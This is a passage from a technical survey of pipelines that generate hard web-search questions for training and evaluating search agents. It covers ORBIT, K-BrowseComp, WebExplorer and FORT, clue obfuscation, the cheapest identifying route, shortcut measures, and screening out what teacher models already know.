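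But under this rule, two clues can still be enough to identify the answer. If the three candidate sets are {Turing, A}, {Turing, B} and {Turing, C}, none contains another, yet any two have only Turing in common. The pipeline also can't list these sets in full on the open web, so it can only estimate whether one contains another.

The pipeline then removes the 2% of questions that Qwen2.5-32B answers correctly without searching. Next, Gemini 2.5 Flash tries to answer each question from the right pages mixed with irrelevant ones. The pipeline drops the question if Gemini can't find an answer, gives a wrong one or finds several. Xia and colleagues released more than 50,000 questions, 16,500 trajectories and the code.

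### Letting a model collect its own facts

In *ORBIT*, Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated questions without building a graph or paying for API access to models or search engines. They chose 15 subject areas, 12 of them inspired by BrowseComp, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research for at least 100 Wikipedia categories in each. They used the titles of pages in those categories as seeds. A script on an old laptop entered each seed into DeepSeek's free chat website, where DeepSeek-V3.1 searched the web and wrote an inverted question with a short answer.

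This stage produced 44,100 questions in two to three months. DeepSeek then searched for evidence that each answer satisfied every part of its question, and 27,100 questions passed. To avoid relying on DeepSeek to check its own questions, Thakur and colleagues downloaded the pages it had cited and had Qwen3-4B answer the questions from them. If its answer didn't match the key, the larger gpt-oss-120b answered the question too. The two models confirmed 19,790 questions. The researchers checked several hundred of the rejected questions with ChatGPT and restored 210, for a total of 20,000. They released the questions, the cited addresses and the code.

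These checks test whether the answer is right, but ORBIT has no filter for difficulty, and one of its published examples is easier than it looks. The question asks for the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging application, then adds clues about the director, the main character, a voice actor and the studio. A solver can probably identify *The Emoji Movie* from the setting alone, and a second search gives the answer, 86 minutes. Thakur and colleagues estimate an average of 4.42 reasoning steps per question by counting the statements needed to verify each answer. In this example, a solver would not need to look up most of those statements.

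### Machine-written and hand-written questions compared

The Korean benchmark K-BrowseComp contains both hand-written and machine-written questions, so the two can be compared. For the machine-written questions, Lee and colleagues collected Korean web pages related to the sources of the hand-written ones. They gave each page to Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, and told it to write a question by working backwards from something on the page. The question could not contain the answer, the page's address or the name that would most easily identify the page. It also had to target a weakness the researchers had seen in other models, such as misreading tables or losing track of constraints.

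When they had simply asked for questions at first, the results were either too easy or badly defined. Giving the agent difficult hand-written examples or a specific weakness to target worked better. The agent had up to four rounds to get each question through three filters:

- The answer must not appear in the results of several web searches.
- A model that receives the full source page must be able to recover the answer.
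- GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash must both fail when they can search the web but don't receive the page.

Of 268 candidate questions, 100 passed (37%), 55 of them in the first round. Most of the 168 rejected questions failed because their answers appeared directly in search results. At least one of the two models could solve 66 of the rejected questions. Much of the web is evidently too well indexed for even a strong model to write hard questions from it.

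The questions that passed differ from the hand-written ones in length and topic. They average 248 characters, compared with 174. The share about entertainment and media fell from 36% to 9%, while the share about science, IT and academia rose from 7% to 33%. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their text, and it reached an ROC AUC of 0.887.

ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen machine-written question a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen hand-written one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With 100 machine-written and 300 hand-written questions, there are 30,000 pairs, so a value of 0.887 means the classifier would rank about 26,600 of them correctly.

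The classifier could be using topic as well as style, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that machines have a recognisable writing style. Ranking questions only by whether they concern science, entertainment or something else would give an ROC AUC of about 0.71. More detailed topics and the difference in length could account for much of the rest. Comparing questions about the same subjects would separate topic from style.

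GPT-5.5 scored 26% on the machine-written questions and 46% on the hand-written ones. But the filters had kept only machine-written questions that two other models had failed, so the lower score doesn't show that Claude writes harder questions than people do.

### Comparing the pipelines

| Pipeline | Source | Graph shape | Answer | Filter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | Wikidata seeds, web pages | Randomly branching | Drawn from a sampled piece | On trajectories only | Unknown |
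| WebSailor-V2 | Seed entities, web pages | Dense, with cycles | Spread over different positions | On trajectories and during training | Unknown |
| DeepDive | KILT and AMiner | Path of 5–9 steps | Attribute of the last entity | GPT-4o with search fails four times | 3,250 |
| OpenSeeker | Crawled web pages | A page and its links | Main subject of the seed page | Model fails from memory, succeeds with evidence | 11,700 |
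| WebShaper | Wikipedia, then the web | Nested conditions | Fixed by the starting question | Answer has the right type, model can't answer directly | 5,000 trajectories |
| InfoSeek | Wikipedia and web pages | Tree | Root of the tree | Model fails from memory, succeeds with evidence | 52,138 |
| ORBIT | Wikipedia titles, web search | None | Chosen by the model | Two rounds of verification | About 20,000 |
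| K-BrowseComp, machine-written | Korean web pages | None | Detail from the page | Search test, evidence test, two models fail | 100 |

The sizes are a poor guide to how much useful training each set provides, because the difficulty filters differ so much. A model may fail to answer a question from memory only because the fact is obscure, even if one search would reveal it. DeepDive and the Korean pipeline filter more strictly by letting the test models search.

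Xia and colleagues nevertheless measure difficulty by how often a model fails to answer from memory. Without searching, Qwen2.5-72B failed on 88.1% of questions built from three entities and 94.1% of those built from seven or more. The rate did not rise steadily (it was 91.7% for four entities and 91.0% for five), and only 269 questions came from the largest trees. Their table gives an overall failure rate of 91.6%, but their text gives 92.7%. If these figures describe the final dataset, the model could still answer about 4,400 questions from memory.

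Giving a model the evidence is a good way to find questions that make no sense or contradict their sources, but the model can't find another answer on a page it never receives. For BrowseComp-ZH, an open-web search for other answers removed 28% of the questions tested. The automatic pipelines have no comparable check, so many of their questions may have a second answer.

How much a second valid answer matters depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories discards the attempts that found the second answer, but the trajectories it keeps are still correct.

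An ambiguous question can do more harm in reinforcement learning. If an agent finds the answer in the key in four of eight attempts and an equally valid answer in the other four, a reward based only on matching the key makes the agent less likely to repeat the choices it made in the second four, even though those searches were just as good.

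## Rewording clues so that they cannot be searched directly

A question written straight from an evidence graph is full of names and dates that an agent can copy into a search engine. The four clues about the invented painter give a birth year, an academy, an exhibiting group and a town. His biography may well contain all four, so an agent that puts them into one query could get the right page as its first result, without working through the list of 250 exhibitors.

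Obfuscation makes a clue harder to search for by replacing a name, date or number with a true but vaguer description. If the question says only that a painter died in a port town, a search for "port town" will match a huge number of pages and may not match his biography. The agent has to work out the town's name from other clues, or find the painter first and then check where he died.

A single phrase left unchanged can make a question easy to search, even when the other clues have been reworded. Deng and colleagues describe a question about a Canadian trade union leader. It identifies his union by an acronym that could also stand for a wrestling organisation, and a city by the origin of its name, an Indigenous word for "grizzly bear", but it repeats his public remark that people in his province wanted to work, not protest. In its second round, the agent searched for that remark with "IWA",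 "Kelowna" and "1980s", and found Jack Munro's name in the results. The agent had evidently worked out the union and the city by then, so those clues hadn't delayed it much either.

### Ways to reword a clue

Deng and colleagues let a language model choose among five operations based on the value's type, distinctiveness and role in the question. The table gives one of their examples of each operation. The last column shows how many values fit the new description.

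| Operation | Exact value | Reworded value | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category generalisation | Harvard University | An Ivy League university in the United States | 8 universities |
| Range relaxation | 1863 | The second half of the nineteenth century | 50 years |
| Meta-attribute description | September 9 | A date whose month and day use the same number | 12 dates |
| Arithmetic encoding | 42 years old | An age that is a multiple of six | 16 ages under 100 |
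| Contrastive exclusion | Wednesday | A weekday that is not Monday | 4 days |

Arithmetic encoding can leave far more possibilities than this. Another of their examples replaces 17,921 with "a five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20", which fits roughly 700 numbers. A short program can check any one of them instantly, but searching the web for all 700 would be impractical.

Contrastive exclusion works only if the writer and the solver have the same alternatives in mind. Deng and colleagues also reword Canada as a country in North America that does not border Mexico. If North America means only Canada, the United States and Mexico, the answer is obvious. If it also includes Central America and the Caribbean, 19 countries fit.

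In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an agent that starts from a simple question and makes it harder over several rounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the agent's two operations in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*. Injection replaces a named entity with a fact about it, and fuzzing replaces it with a more general description. For the painter's academy, injection might give "the academy that moved into a former customs house in 1871", and fuzzing might give "an academy in a capital".

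If only one academy moved into a customs house in 1871, the injected clue excludes as many painters as the academy's name did, but the solver has to find the name first. Fuzzing, by contrast, loses information, because many academies are in capitals and the solver cannot find out by searching which one the author meant. The injected clue's weakness is that "customs house" and "1871" are good search terms, though a later round could fuzz those too.

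Du and colleagues reword the entities and the question in separate steps. They first replace the entities in the evidence graph with vague descriptions and leave the links between them unchanged. A model then rewrites the original question using the descriptions in the reworded graph. It doesn't have to invent descriptions at this stage, only to fit them in while keeping the logic of the question intact. The academy also has the same description wherever it appears, which makes its name less likely to survive in one of the clues. But rewording each entity separately doesn't show how many candidates fit all the descriptions together.

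### Why vague questions grow long

With vaguer clues, the painter's question might look like this:

| Exact clue | Share of painters | Reworded clue | Share of painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1863 | 1 in 100 | Born in the second half of the nineteenth century | 1 in 4 |
| Taught at a named academy | 1 in 50 | Taught at an academy in a capital | 1 in 5 |
| Exhibited with a named group | 1 in 40 | Exhibited with a short-lived group | 1 in 4 |
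| Died in a named town | 1 in 200 | Died in a port town | 1 in 10 |

If the clues are independent, 1 painter in 800 now fits all four, compared with 1 in 40 million before. Among 10,000 painters, the expected number of others who fit rises from 0.00025 to 12.5. The question almost certainly has several correct answers, so the author has to add more constraints.

Suppose each new clue is also vague and fits one painter in four. If m is the expected number of other painters who fit the whole question, the chance that none do is about e⁻ᵐ.

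| Clues added | Clues in total | Other painters expected | Chance of a unique answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12.5 | Below 0.001% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.78 | 46% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 8 | 12 | 0.0002 | 99.98% |

The author needs four more clues for a 95% chance of a unique answer, and eight more to make a unique answer as likely as it was with the four exact clues. The original question fits in one sentence, while twelve clues fill a paragraph. Real questions may need even more, because clues about one life tend to overlap. For example, nearly everyone who taught at an academy in a capital also lived in a capital, so adding that the painter once lived in one rules out almost no one.

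The extra clues also make a proposed answer harder to check. A solver has to verify twelve facts instead of four, and people could reasonably disagree about some of them, such as whether a group that lasted nine years was short-lived.

An author can keep the question shorter by leaving one clue exact. Restoring the birth year to the four vague clues reduces the expected number of other painters from 12.5 to 0.5, a larger reduction than two more vague clues would achieve. A year on its own is also a weaker search term than a name, because so many pages contain it. Another option is injection, which hides a name without adding candidates, but each hidden name needs a description long enough to identify it.

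### Removing the most revealing details

In *WebExplorer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made questions harder mainly by removing information. Their pipeline gives a language model a seed entity from Wikipedia and three BrowseComp questions as examples. The model explores the web starting from the seed and writes a first question. It then revises the question over five rounds, removing the most revealing details, making dates, places and names vaguer, and looking for other ways to describe anything still mentioned explicitly. The pipeline produced about 40,000 questions.

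They publish two versions of a football question, one from before rewriting and one from after. Both ask in which minute a player scored the winning goal of a cup final, and the answer is the 83rd. The first version says that the winning club beat Manchester United in an FA Cup final, and that the club's chairman had refereed a World Cup match exactly 26 years earlier. It also gives the scorer's age at death. An agent could ignore the clue about the referee and find the match by going through the finals that Manchester United lost.

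The rewritten version omits the age, the 26 years and the FA Cup, and calls Manchester United a "First Division giant". It identifies the World Cup as the one that ended without a knockout final. It also adds details, such as the scorer's rejection by his favourite childhood club. Even so, the question shrinks from about 110 words to fewer than 80.

This question still has only one answer after some clues are removed because it is mostly multi-hop. Only the 1950 World Cup ended without a knockout final, and only one of its referees is likely to have been connected to a later cup-winning club. Once a solver has found the cup final, the remaining facts about the scorer only confirm the answer. In a parallel question like the one about the painter, more candidates fit if any of the vague clues is removed.

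The rewriting also made the question less accurate. The referee was the club's chairman, but in the new version he "guided" it to victory, which sounds more like a manager. The new version also refers to "such an occasion" without first mentioning a cup final. A solver who looks for a referee who became a manager could waste a lot of time.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its accuracy fell from 86.6% on the first versions of the questions to 67.1% on the final ones, and its average number of tool-calling turns rose from 7.9 to 9.9. The increase in turns suggests that the questions became harder to search. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because faults introduced by the rewriting would also lower accuracy.

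The same problem affects their comparison with other datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 35.0% of the *WebSailor* questions correctly, but it used fewer turns on them (8.2 on average) than on the rewritten *WebExplorer* questions. The *WebSailor* questions may be hard in a way that makes the model stop searching sooner, or more of them may be faulty.

### Too little obfuscation and too much

Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of obfuscation by switching it off and leaving the rest of their pipeline unchanged. They tested 3,000 questions from each version.

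| Measure | With obfuscation | Without obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.2% | 78.8% |
| Retrieval calls per successful attempt | 92.3 | 72.7 |
| Round in which the right answer first appears | 16.1 | 9.3 |

Without obfuscation, successful agents came across the answer much earlier. Some of the gain in accuracy may instead be because exact clues leave less room for a second answer.

The pipeline tries to correct clues that are obfuscated too little or too much. A search agent attempts each draft. If the agent succeeds with fewer than 30 retrieval calls, the pipeline makes the clues vaguer or replaces them. If the agent fails, the pipeline treats the draft as ambiguous or too vague and narrows the clues. The pipeline revises each draft at most once.

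One of their drafts did not obscure its clues enough. It asked for the director of a film that came out in the same year as an aviation incident, in which the Soviet Union shot down an aircraft that had left from a place with four runways. These details identified the incident and therefore the year. The draft also said that the digits of the film's running time in minutes summed to 10, which left few films to consider.

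The revision describes the aircraft only as one that "a certain country" shot down during the Cold War, on a flight that began at an international airport. The digits of the film's running time now sum to a multiple of 5, which only doubles the number of possible running times, from 10 to 20, for films between 100 and 199 minutes long. Most of the added difficulty probably comes from hiding the year.

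Another draft was so vague that it also fitted an unrelated person. It described a politician whose party had its headquarters in "a certain European capital" and who had served as a minister in "a region". The revision changed these phrases to "the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe" and "a federated state". The first change narrows more than 40 possible capitals to two or three without naming the city.

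To see whether revision damaged the questions, Deng and colleagues had three annotators examine 50 drafts that had been too easy and 50 that the agent had failed to solve, each before and after revision. The annotators did not know which version they were reading. The number with a unique answer fell from 48 to 46 among the easy drafts and rose from 36 to 45 among the unsolved ones. The drop of two could easily be chance, but the gain of nine suggests that narrowing the clues helps.

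Most of the unsolved drafts already had only one answer, so at least some of them may just have been hard. Narrowing the clues in a draft that already has a single answer makes it easier without fixing a flaw.

### Wordplay

Some question writers describe how a name is spelled or what else it could mean, instead of describing the thing it refers to. *LiveBrowseComp* has a hand-written question whose answer is WorkTime, a software product. In the clues, the product's name comes from a term related to labour, which was also the subject of a technical report from about three years before "the total solar eclipse that occurred in North America". The report's publisher is the world's main intergovernmental health body, and its acronym, WHO, is also an English interrogative pronoun. The product's developer is based in Canada and has a name that includes a word for a bird that builds a home.

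The agency is the World Health Organization (WHO). A search engine is unlikely to find it from the words "interrogative pronoun", but a language model can solve this part without searching. Even without the pun, the reference to the main health body identifies the agency. The clue makes the question longer and more confusing but adds almost no searching.

The bird clue is more useful. It refers to the developer, NesterSoft, and "nester" is hard to guess but easy to recognise in a list of Canadian software companies. The eclipse clue is ambiguous because North America had total eclipses in both 2017 and 2024, so the report could date from about 2014 or about 2021.

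Puns test whether a model can solve riddles, which is at most a small part of searching the web. Even ordinary obfuscation trains a limited set of skills. In *WebSailor-V2*, Li and colleagues say that obfuscation makes a model infer what a vague description refers to, form and test hypotheses over several searches, and combine evidence from different sources. They call these skills crucial but "only a subset of the capabilities required" for a superhuman web agent. They say they therefore added other kinds of uncertainty to their own questions, but they don't specify which kinds when they describe how they wrote them.

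## When a long list of constraints is not a hard question

Rewording makes each clue harder to search for, but a question's difficulty also depends on how many of its clues a solver can ignore. In the exact version of the painter question, only 1 painter in a million fits the birth year, the academy and the town, so the expected number of other matches among 10,000 painters is 0.01.

The fourth clue, the exhibiting group, lowers that number to 0.00025. The author has to find and source another fact to gain this extra certainty. A solver who has found a painter with the right birth year, academy and town has little reason to look up the group.

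An identifying subset is any group of a question's constraints that leaves only the correct answer. The table shows how likely different groups of the painter's clues are to be identifying, if the clues are independent.

| Clues used | Other painters expected | Chance that no other painter fits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year, town | 0.5 | 61% |
| Birth year, academy, group | 0.05 | 95% |
| Birth year, academy, town | 0.01 | 99% |
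| All four | 0.00025 | 99.98% |

The birth year, academy and group are the weakest three clues, so any three will probably do.

### The cheapest route to the answer

Deng and colleagues use identifying subsets to work out the least searching a question can require. They write a question as q = (X, C, Σ), where X is the set of possible answers, C is the set of constraints, and Σ is the search tool, including what it returns for each query. A group of constraints P is an identifying subset if its candidate set, Ans(P), contains only the correct answer, y\*.

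They define D(q) as the lowest average number of retrieval calls that any solver could achieve if it knew nothing about the subject in advance and never guessed. The solver can use a name or value in a query only if the question contains it or an earlier result revealed it. It can answer only after retrieving evidence that a candidate satisfies an identifying subset.

For one identifying subset P, Q(P) is the smallest number of calls that could retrieve evidence for every constraint in P while obeying the rule about queries. The cheapest identifying route, Q\*, is the smallest of these values:

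Q\* = min {Q(P) : Ans(P) = {y\*}}

D(q) ≥ Q\*

This holds because the solver can't stop until it has verified some identifying subset P. By then its calls form a valid route for P, so it has made at least Q(P) calls, and Q(P) can't be less than Q\*.

Two properties of the evidence set a minimum for Q(P). Evidence dispersion, M(P), is the number of calls needed to collect all the evidence if the solver already knew what to search for. Dependency depth, dep(P), is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each needs something that the previous one revealed, measured on the route where this chain is shortest. A route can't be shorter than either number:

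Q(P) ≥ max(M(P), dep(P))

In the running example, the answer is a botanist who described a fern named after a mountain range and was president of a botanical society in a year whose digits sum to seven. Another clue is about a second student of the botanist's doctoral advisor. If one page mentions both the fern and the presidency, M is 1 for those two clues. If the question names the advisor, a solver can immediately search for the advisor's students, which shortens the chain.

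If one searchable clue fits only the answer, Q\* is 1, because the solver can write the query from the question alone and the result verifies an identifying subset. Q\* is also 1 if a single query with the painter's birth year, academy and town returns his biography. This holds even if the pipeline collected hundreds of other entities around him, because Q\* depends only on the shortest route, not on the size of the evidence graph.

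The definitions also imply that adding a clue to a question with a unique answer can never raise Q\*. Every group of clues that identified the answer before still does, and the solver can still write the same queries. The new clue may lower Q\* by opening an easier route to the answer.

To raise the minimum number of clues needed to identify the answer, an author has to weaken or remove clues until no small group is enough. The eight-clue vague version of the painter question does this fairly well. Removing two of the clues added to the original four raises the expected number of other painters who fit from 0.049 to 0.78, so a solver needs nearly all eight.

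A question with a low Q\* can still require a long search, although a high Q\* guarantees one for any solver that doesn't guess. Suppose the only practical way to find the painter is through the list of 250 exhibitors. The shortest route is two calls, one for the list and one for his biography. But a solver that can't tell which of the 250 names is right will open about 125 biographies on average. Deng and colleagues account for this with the size of the candidate set, which affects how far D(q) exceeds Q\*.

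A real agent may also need fewer calls than D(q), because it can use memorized facts or guess. Nobody can calculate Q\* for a question on the open web, since that would require knowing every candidate and every page the search tool might return.

### Four shortcuts and how FORT tries to prevent them

Deng and colleagues built FORT, a pipeline meant to prevent four kinds of shortcut. They illustrate each kind with a question from existing open datasets.

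A single source may cover several clues. One question asks for a holding company in the Pacific whose origins go back to a hotelier's businesses in Apia, Samoa, in the early 1900s. The agent put most of these clues into its first query, and one search result described Grey Investment Group as a Samoan investment company in tourism and hospitality with assets across the Pacific.

To spread out the evidence, FORT collects facts from different kinds of sources. It also derives facts that a page is unlikely to state outright. For example, it can calculate how much older a scientist's advisor was than the scientist from their birth years.

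One clue may also be too selective. Another question asks for a year in the middle of the twentieth century and gives four clues, about a refugee convention, a UN agency, the first regular colour programmes on a US television network and a grappling contest in South America. The agent first searched for the television clue alone, and the results pointed to June 1951. It then checked 1951, the correct answer, against the other clues. The clue about the UN agency is only that its mandate overlaps with that of a larger organisation, which doesn't restrict the year.

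FORT therefore has a language model judge whether each fact is too distinctive. For Marie Curie, it would use her work at a university in France rather than her Nobel Prizes in two sciences. But facts that aren't distinctive separately can still identify someone together. The painter's birth year fits 100 people and his town fits 50, yet the two together have a 61% chance of identifying him. FORT also removes redundant facts before it writes the question, although on the open web it can only estimate which facts are redundant.

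Names, numbers and phrases exposed in a question can let an agent skip the steps that were meant to reveal them, as the trade union leader's remark did. FORT replaces the names of intermediate entities with phrases such as "the artist" or "the institution" and makes exact values vaguer.

Finally, the solver may already know the answer. One question starts from a coastal town with a surviving machine from the age of telegraphy, moves to a Roman conqueror associated with the town, and then asks which legendary queen died after a naval battle. The agent named Cleopatra before making any tool call, because the description of the conqueror and the queen was enough without identifying the town. FORT tries to avoid this by starting its graphs from obscure entities.

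These controls can still miss a route that nobody thought of, which is one reason FORT tests and revises each draft with a strong search agent. FORT counts the agent's retrieval calls and checks whether the agent comes across the answer too early or names it before finding evidence. If the agent already knew the answer, FORT can replace the entity at the root of the graph.

### Measuring how early the answer appears

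Deng and colleagues use three measures to look for shortcuts in an agent's successful trajectories:

- **Retrieval calls:** the average number of calls per trajectory.
- **First appearance:** the average round in which the correct answer first appears in the retrieved text.
- **Named before evidence:** the share of trajectories in which the agent proposes the correct answer before any retrieved evidence reveals it.

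A language model decides whether a trajectory belongs in the third group. Three annotators judged 200 of the trajectories without seeing the model's decisions. They found that the agent had named the answer early in 89% of the trajectories the model flagged and in 3% of those it didn't. If these rates hold for every dataset, the errors partly cancel out, and a measured share of 31.9% would correspond to a true share of about 30%, and 10.7% to about 12%.

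The researchers compared FORT with six open datasets. Three of these, MiroVerse-Voyager, DeepResearch-9K and REDSearcher, also contain training questions for search agents but come from other projects. An agent attempted 200 random questions from each dataset with the same search settings. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba. Accuracy covers all 200 questions, and the other columns cover only those the model answered correctly.

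| Dataset | First appearance (round) | Retrieval calls | Named before evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

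The answer appears much later in FORT than in the other datasets. REDSearcher is the best comparison because the agent was about as accurate on it but needed 49 fewer calls and came across the answer 28 rounds earlier.

Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that questions require a long search. On DeepResearch-9K, the agent failed on half of the questions, but when it succeeded, the answer had usually appeared within the first few rounds. Some of the failures may come from wrong answer keys. For FORT, a manual audit found that 94% of the questions accepted without revision had a unique answer, so ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the agent's failures.

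In the same test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, successful runs for OpenSeeker averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average. In 20.0% of these runs, the agent named the answer before finding evidence. If each round makes about one call, 95% of the calls came after the answer had appeared.

The safeguards that Du and colleagues built into OpenSeeker should have prevented this. But their requirement for several steps applies only to their own graph, and the web may offer a more direct route. They also tested memory with only one model, so a different agent may know more of the answers or guess better.

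On a parallel question, though, the agent may need a long search even when the answer appears early. In the painter question, the list of 250 exhibitors contains the right name, so the measure would record a hit as soon as the agent opened the list. The agent might still have to read more than a hundred biographies to pick him out. Without examining what the agent did after round 2.5, we can't tell how many of the later calls on OpenSeeker's questions were checks and how many were part of the search.

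The measures also depend heavily on the agent. With Qwen instead of DeepSeek, the average number of calls on OpenSeeker's questions rises from 50.2 to 84.7, and the first appearance moves from round 2.5 to 9.3. FORT had the most calls and the latest first appearance with both agents, so its lead is more reliable than any single figure. But neither agent necessarily finds the shortest route, so the number of calls can't serve as an estimate of Q\*.

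Leaving out failed runs can also distort the comparison, because the questions an agent solves are likely to be the easier ones in each dataset. With DeepSeek, failed runs, like successful ones, averaged more calls on FORT (169.5) than on REDSearcher (135.2).

#### Removing the controls one at a time

In an earlier version of the paper, Deng and colleagues removed FORT's controls one after another in a test on 2,000 questions. Each row below also lacks the controls named in the rows above it. To remove the preference for obscure entities, they had GPT-5.5 choose well-known replacements and rebuilt the questions.

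| Control removed | Accuracy | Retrieval calls | First appearance (round) | Named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 141.9 | 46.5 | 11.4% |
| Cycles in the graph | 36.5% | 124.8 | 42.7 | 12.6% |
| Obscure entities | 42.7% | 101.2 | 39.6 | 15.0% |
| Derived facts | 53.2% | 87.7 | 38.3 | 16.3% |
| Varied sources | 57.4% | 74.3 | 36.8 | 17.7% |
| Preference for generic facts | 65.0% | 69.5 | 35.3 | 20.3% |
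| Rewording of exact values | 81.6% | 43.7 | 11.8 | 22.3% |

Removing the first five controls halved the number of calls but made the answer first appear only 11 rounds earlier. Removing the rewording then made it appear another 23 or 24 rounds earlier. Exposed names and numbers seem to be the main reason that answers appear early, but the order of removal matters, because the researchers removed the rewording last, when no other control was left to compensate for it.

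The current version also reports that, for drafts the agent had solved through a shortcut, revision raised the average number of calls from 28.7 to 55.6 and moved the first appearance from round 5.4 to round 12.1. Revision fixed 70% of these drafts. After revision, the agent solved 40% of the drafts it had previously failed to solve.

Part of both improvements may be due to chance. FORT chose drafts for repair because one run had been unusually short or had failed, and a second run on the same draft would often be longer or succeed anyway. Rerunning the unrevised drafts would show how much of each improvement comes from the revisions.

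### Screening out what the teacher already knows

FORT chooses obscure entities in the hope that no model has learned much about them. In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead check this by questioning the teacher model itself. A teacher that has already learned about the entities in a question can solve it with little searching, so the student has fewer searches to learn from.

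In the researchers' first test, which used 300 questions for each of three teachers, a longer path through the evidence graph did not reliably make questions harder to answer from memory. Without search tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 24% of questions from one-step paths, 35% from two-step paths, 41% from three-step paths and 29% from four-step paths. This may be because a longer path has more chances to reach something famous, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

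To measure familiarity, they had each teacher write a short factual paragraph about a question's seed entity without searching, then search the web to check up to eight of the paragraph's claims. The familiarity score was the share of those claims it could confirm. Kimi-K3 correctly answered 81% of the questions whose seeds scored at least 0.75 and 46% of those whose seeds scored below 0.25. Across the three teachers, the score was better than guessing at predicting closed-book success, but not by much, with ROC AUCs from 0.60 to 0.71.

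Checking paragraphs for every entity in a large graph is too slow, so they also tried asking the teacher directly, in a single prompt, whether it knows enough specific facts about the named entity to answer detailed questions. They told it to say no if in doubt. For GLM-5.1, this took about 5 seconds per entity instead of 108.

In the screened pipeline, Liu and colleagues asked the teacher this question about every possible seed and every entity that might extend the path, and kept only those it marked as unknown. They left the other steps unchanged. They then trained students on equal numbers of trajectories from the screened and unscreened pipelines, with 1,490 per pipeline for GLM-5.1 and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 2,200 per pipeline for Kimi-K3. The closed-book figures below come from the earlier test on unscreened questions. The student scores are averages of three runs on 130 BrowseComp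 questions.

| Teacher | Closed-book accuracy, seed known | Closed-book accuracy, seed unknown | Student accuracy, unscreened | Student accuracy, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 36% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 27% | 25.9% | 32.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 84% | 57% | 55.1% | 63.6% |

Kimi-K3 still answered 57% of the questions from memory when it had reported no knowledge of the seed. It may have recalled other entities in the question or underreported its knowledge. This result is a good reason to screen the later entities too, but the study doesn't report closed-book accuracy for questions from the fully screened pipeline.

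The teachers searched more on the screened questions. GLM-5.1's average number of turns rose from 24.0 to 32.3 and Kimi-K3's from 25.5 to 31.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed, from 39.2 to 40.1. The share of questions GLM-5.1 solved fell from 77% to 65%. Some of that fall may come from faulty questions, because obscure entities have fewer sources to check a fact against.

Liu and colleagues also kept trajectories that ended in a wrong answer, which probably made up about a third of GLM-5.1's screened training data. The student model still improved, perhaps because it learned more about how to search than about what to answer.

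All three students did better with screening, by 8 to 11 questions out of 130. That is encouraging, but the screened and unscreened pipelines built separate graphs and questions, so the two sets may also differ in topic or quality. Screening the entities in one shared pool of graphs would give a cleaner comparison.

The teachers mostly agreed on which entities they recognised, with any two giving the same answer for 84% to 90% of a shared list of 5,995. Liu and colleagues therefore had Kimi-K3 screen 7,143 graphs built for the other two teachers, then wrote new questions from the paths it didn't recognise. This added 5,411 trajectories to Kimi-K3's original 2,200 and raised the student's score from 63.6% to 66.4%, a small gain from about three and a half times as much data.

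## Whether agents find the answer or guess it and check

When a teacher model answers a training question from memory, its student loses some practice at searching. Answering from memory also makes test scores harder to interpret. An agent can guess the answer from memory and search only to confirm it. If the guess is right, the agent scores as well as one that found the answer by searching.

Inverted questions make guessing unusually attractive. The answer is already on the web and won't change, so it may well have been in a model's training data. The question gives many details about the answer, and a model with broad training data may connect a few of them even if no single page does. A guess is also easy to check.

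In the painter example, suppose a model can recall ten of the 250 exhibitors, with a 40% chance that the right painter is among them. If it checks those ten first and then works through the other 240, it will open about 80 biographies on average, compared with about 125 for a model that recalls none. Guessing first is therefore an efficient way to find the answer, but it's a problem for a developer who wants to measure how well the agent would search for something it has never read about.

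### Answering with no tools

*LiveBrowseComp* reports three experiments on this. In the first, six models had no tools and answered questions from memory on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and two broader tests, HLE (expert-level academic questions) and GAIA (tasks for a general assistant). Across the 24 combinations of model and test, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. On BrowseComp, it ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

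MiniMax needed only one success in four attempts at each question, so its average accuracy could be from about 11% to 44.5%. If it were equally likely to succeed on every question, it would get about 14% right per attempt.

With search tools, pass@4 rose to 73.0% for MiniMax and 69.8% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek nearly caught up despite knowing less than half as many answers from memory, so searching would probably have led a good agent to many of the answers MiniMax already knew. Subtracting a closed-book score from a score with tools therefore doesn't show how much searching an agent did.

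Some models had scored well from memory much earlier. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that, without web access, OpenAI's o1 scored 29.1% on BrowseComp-ZH and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.3%.

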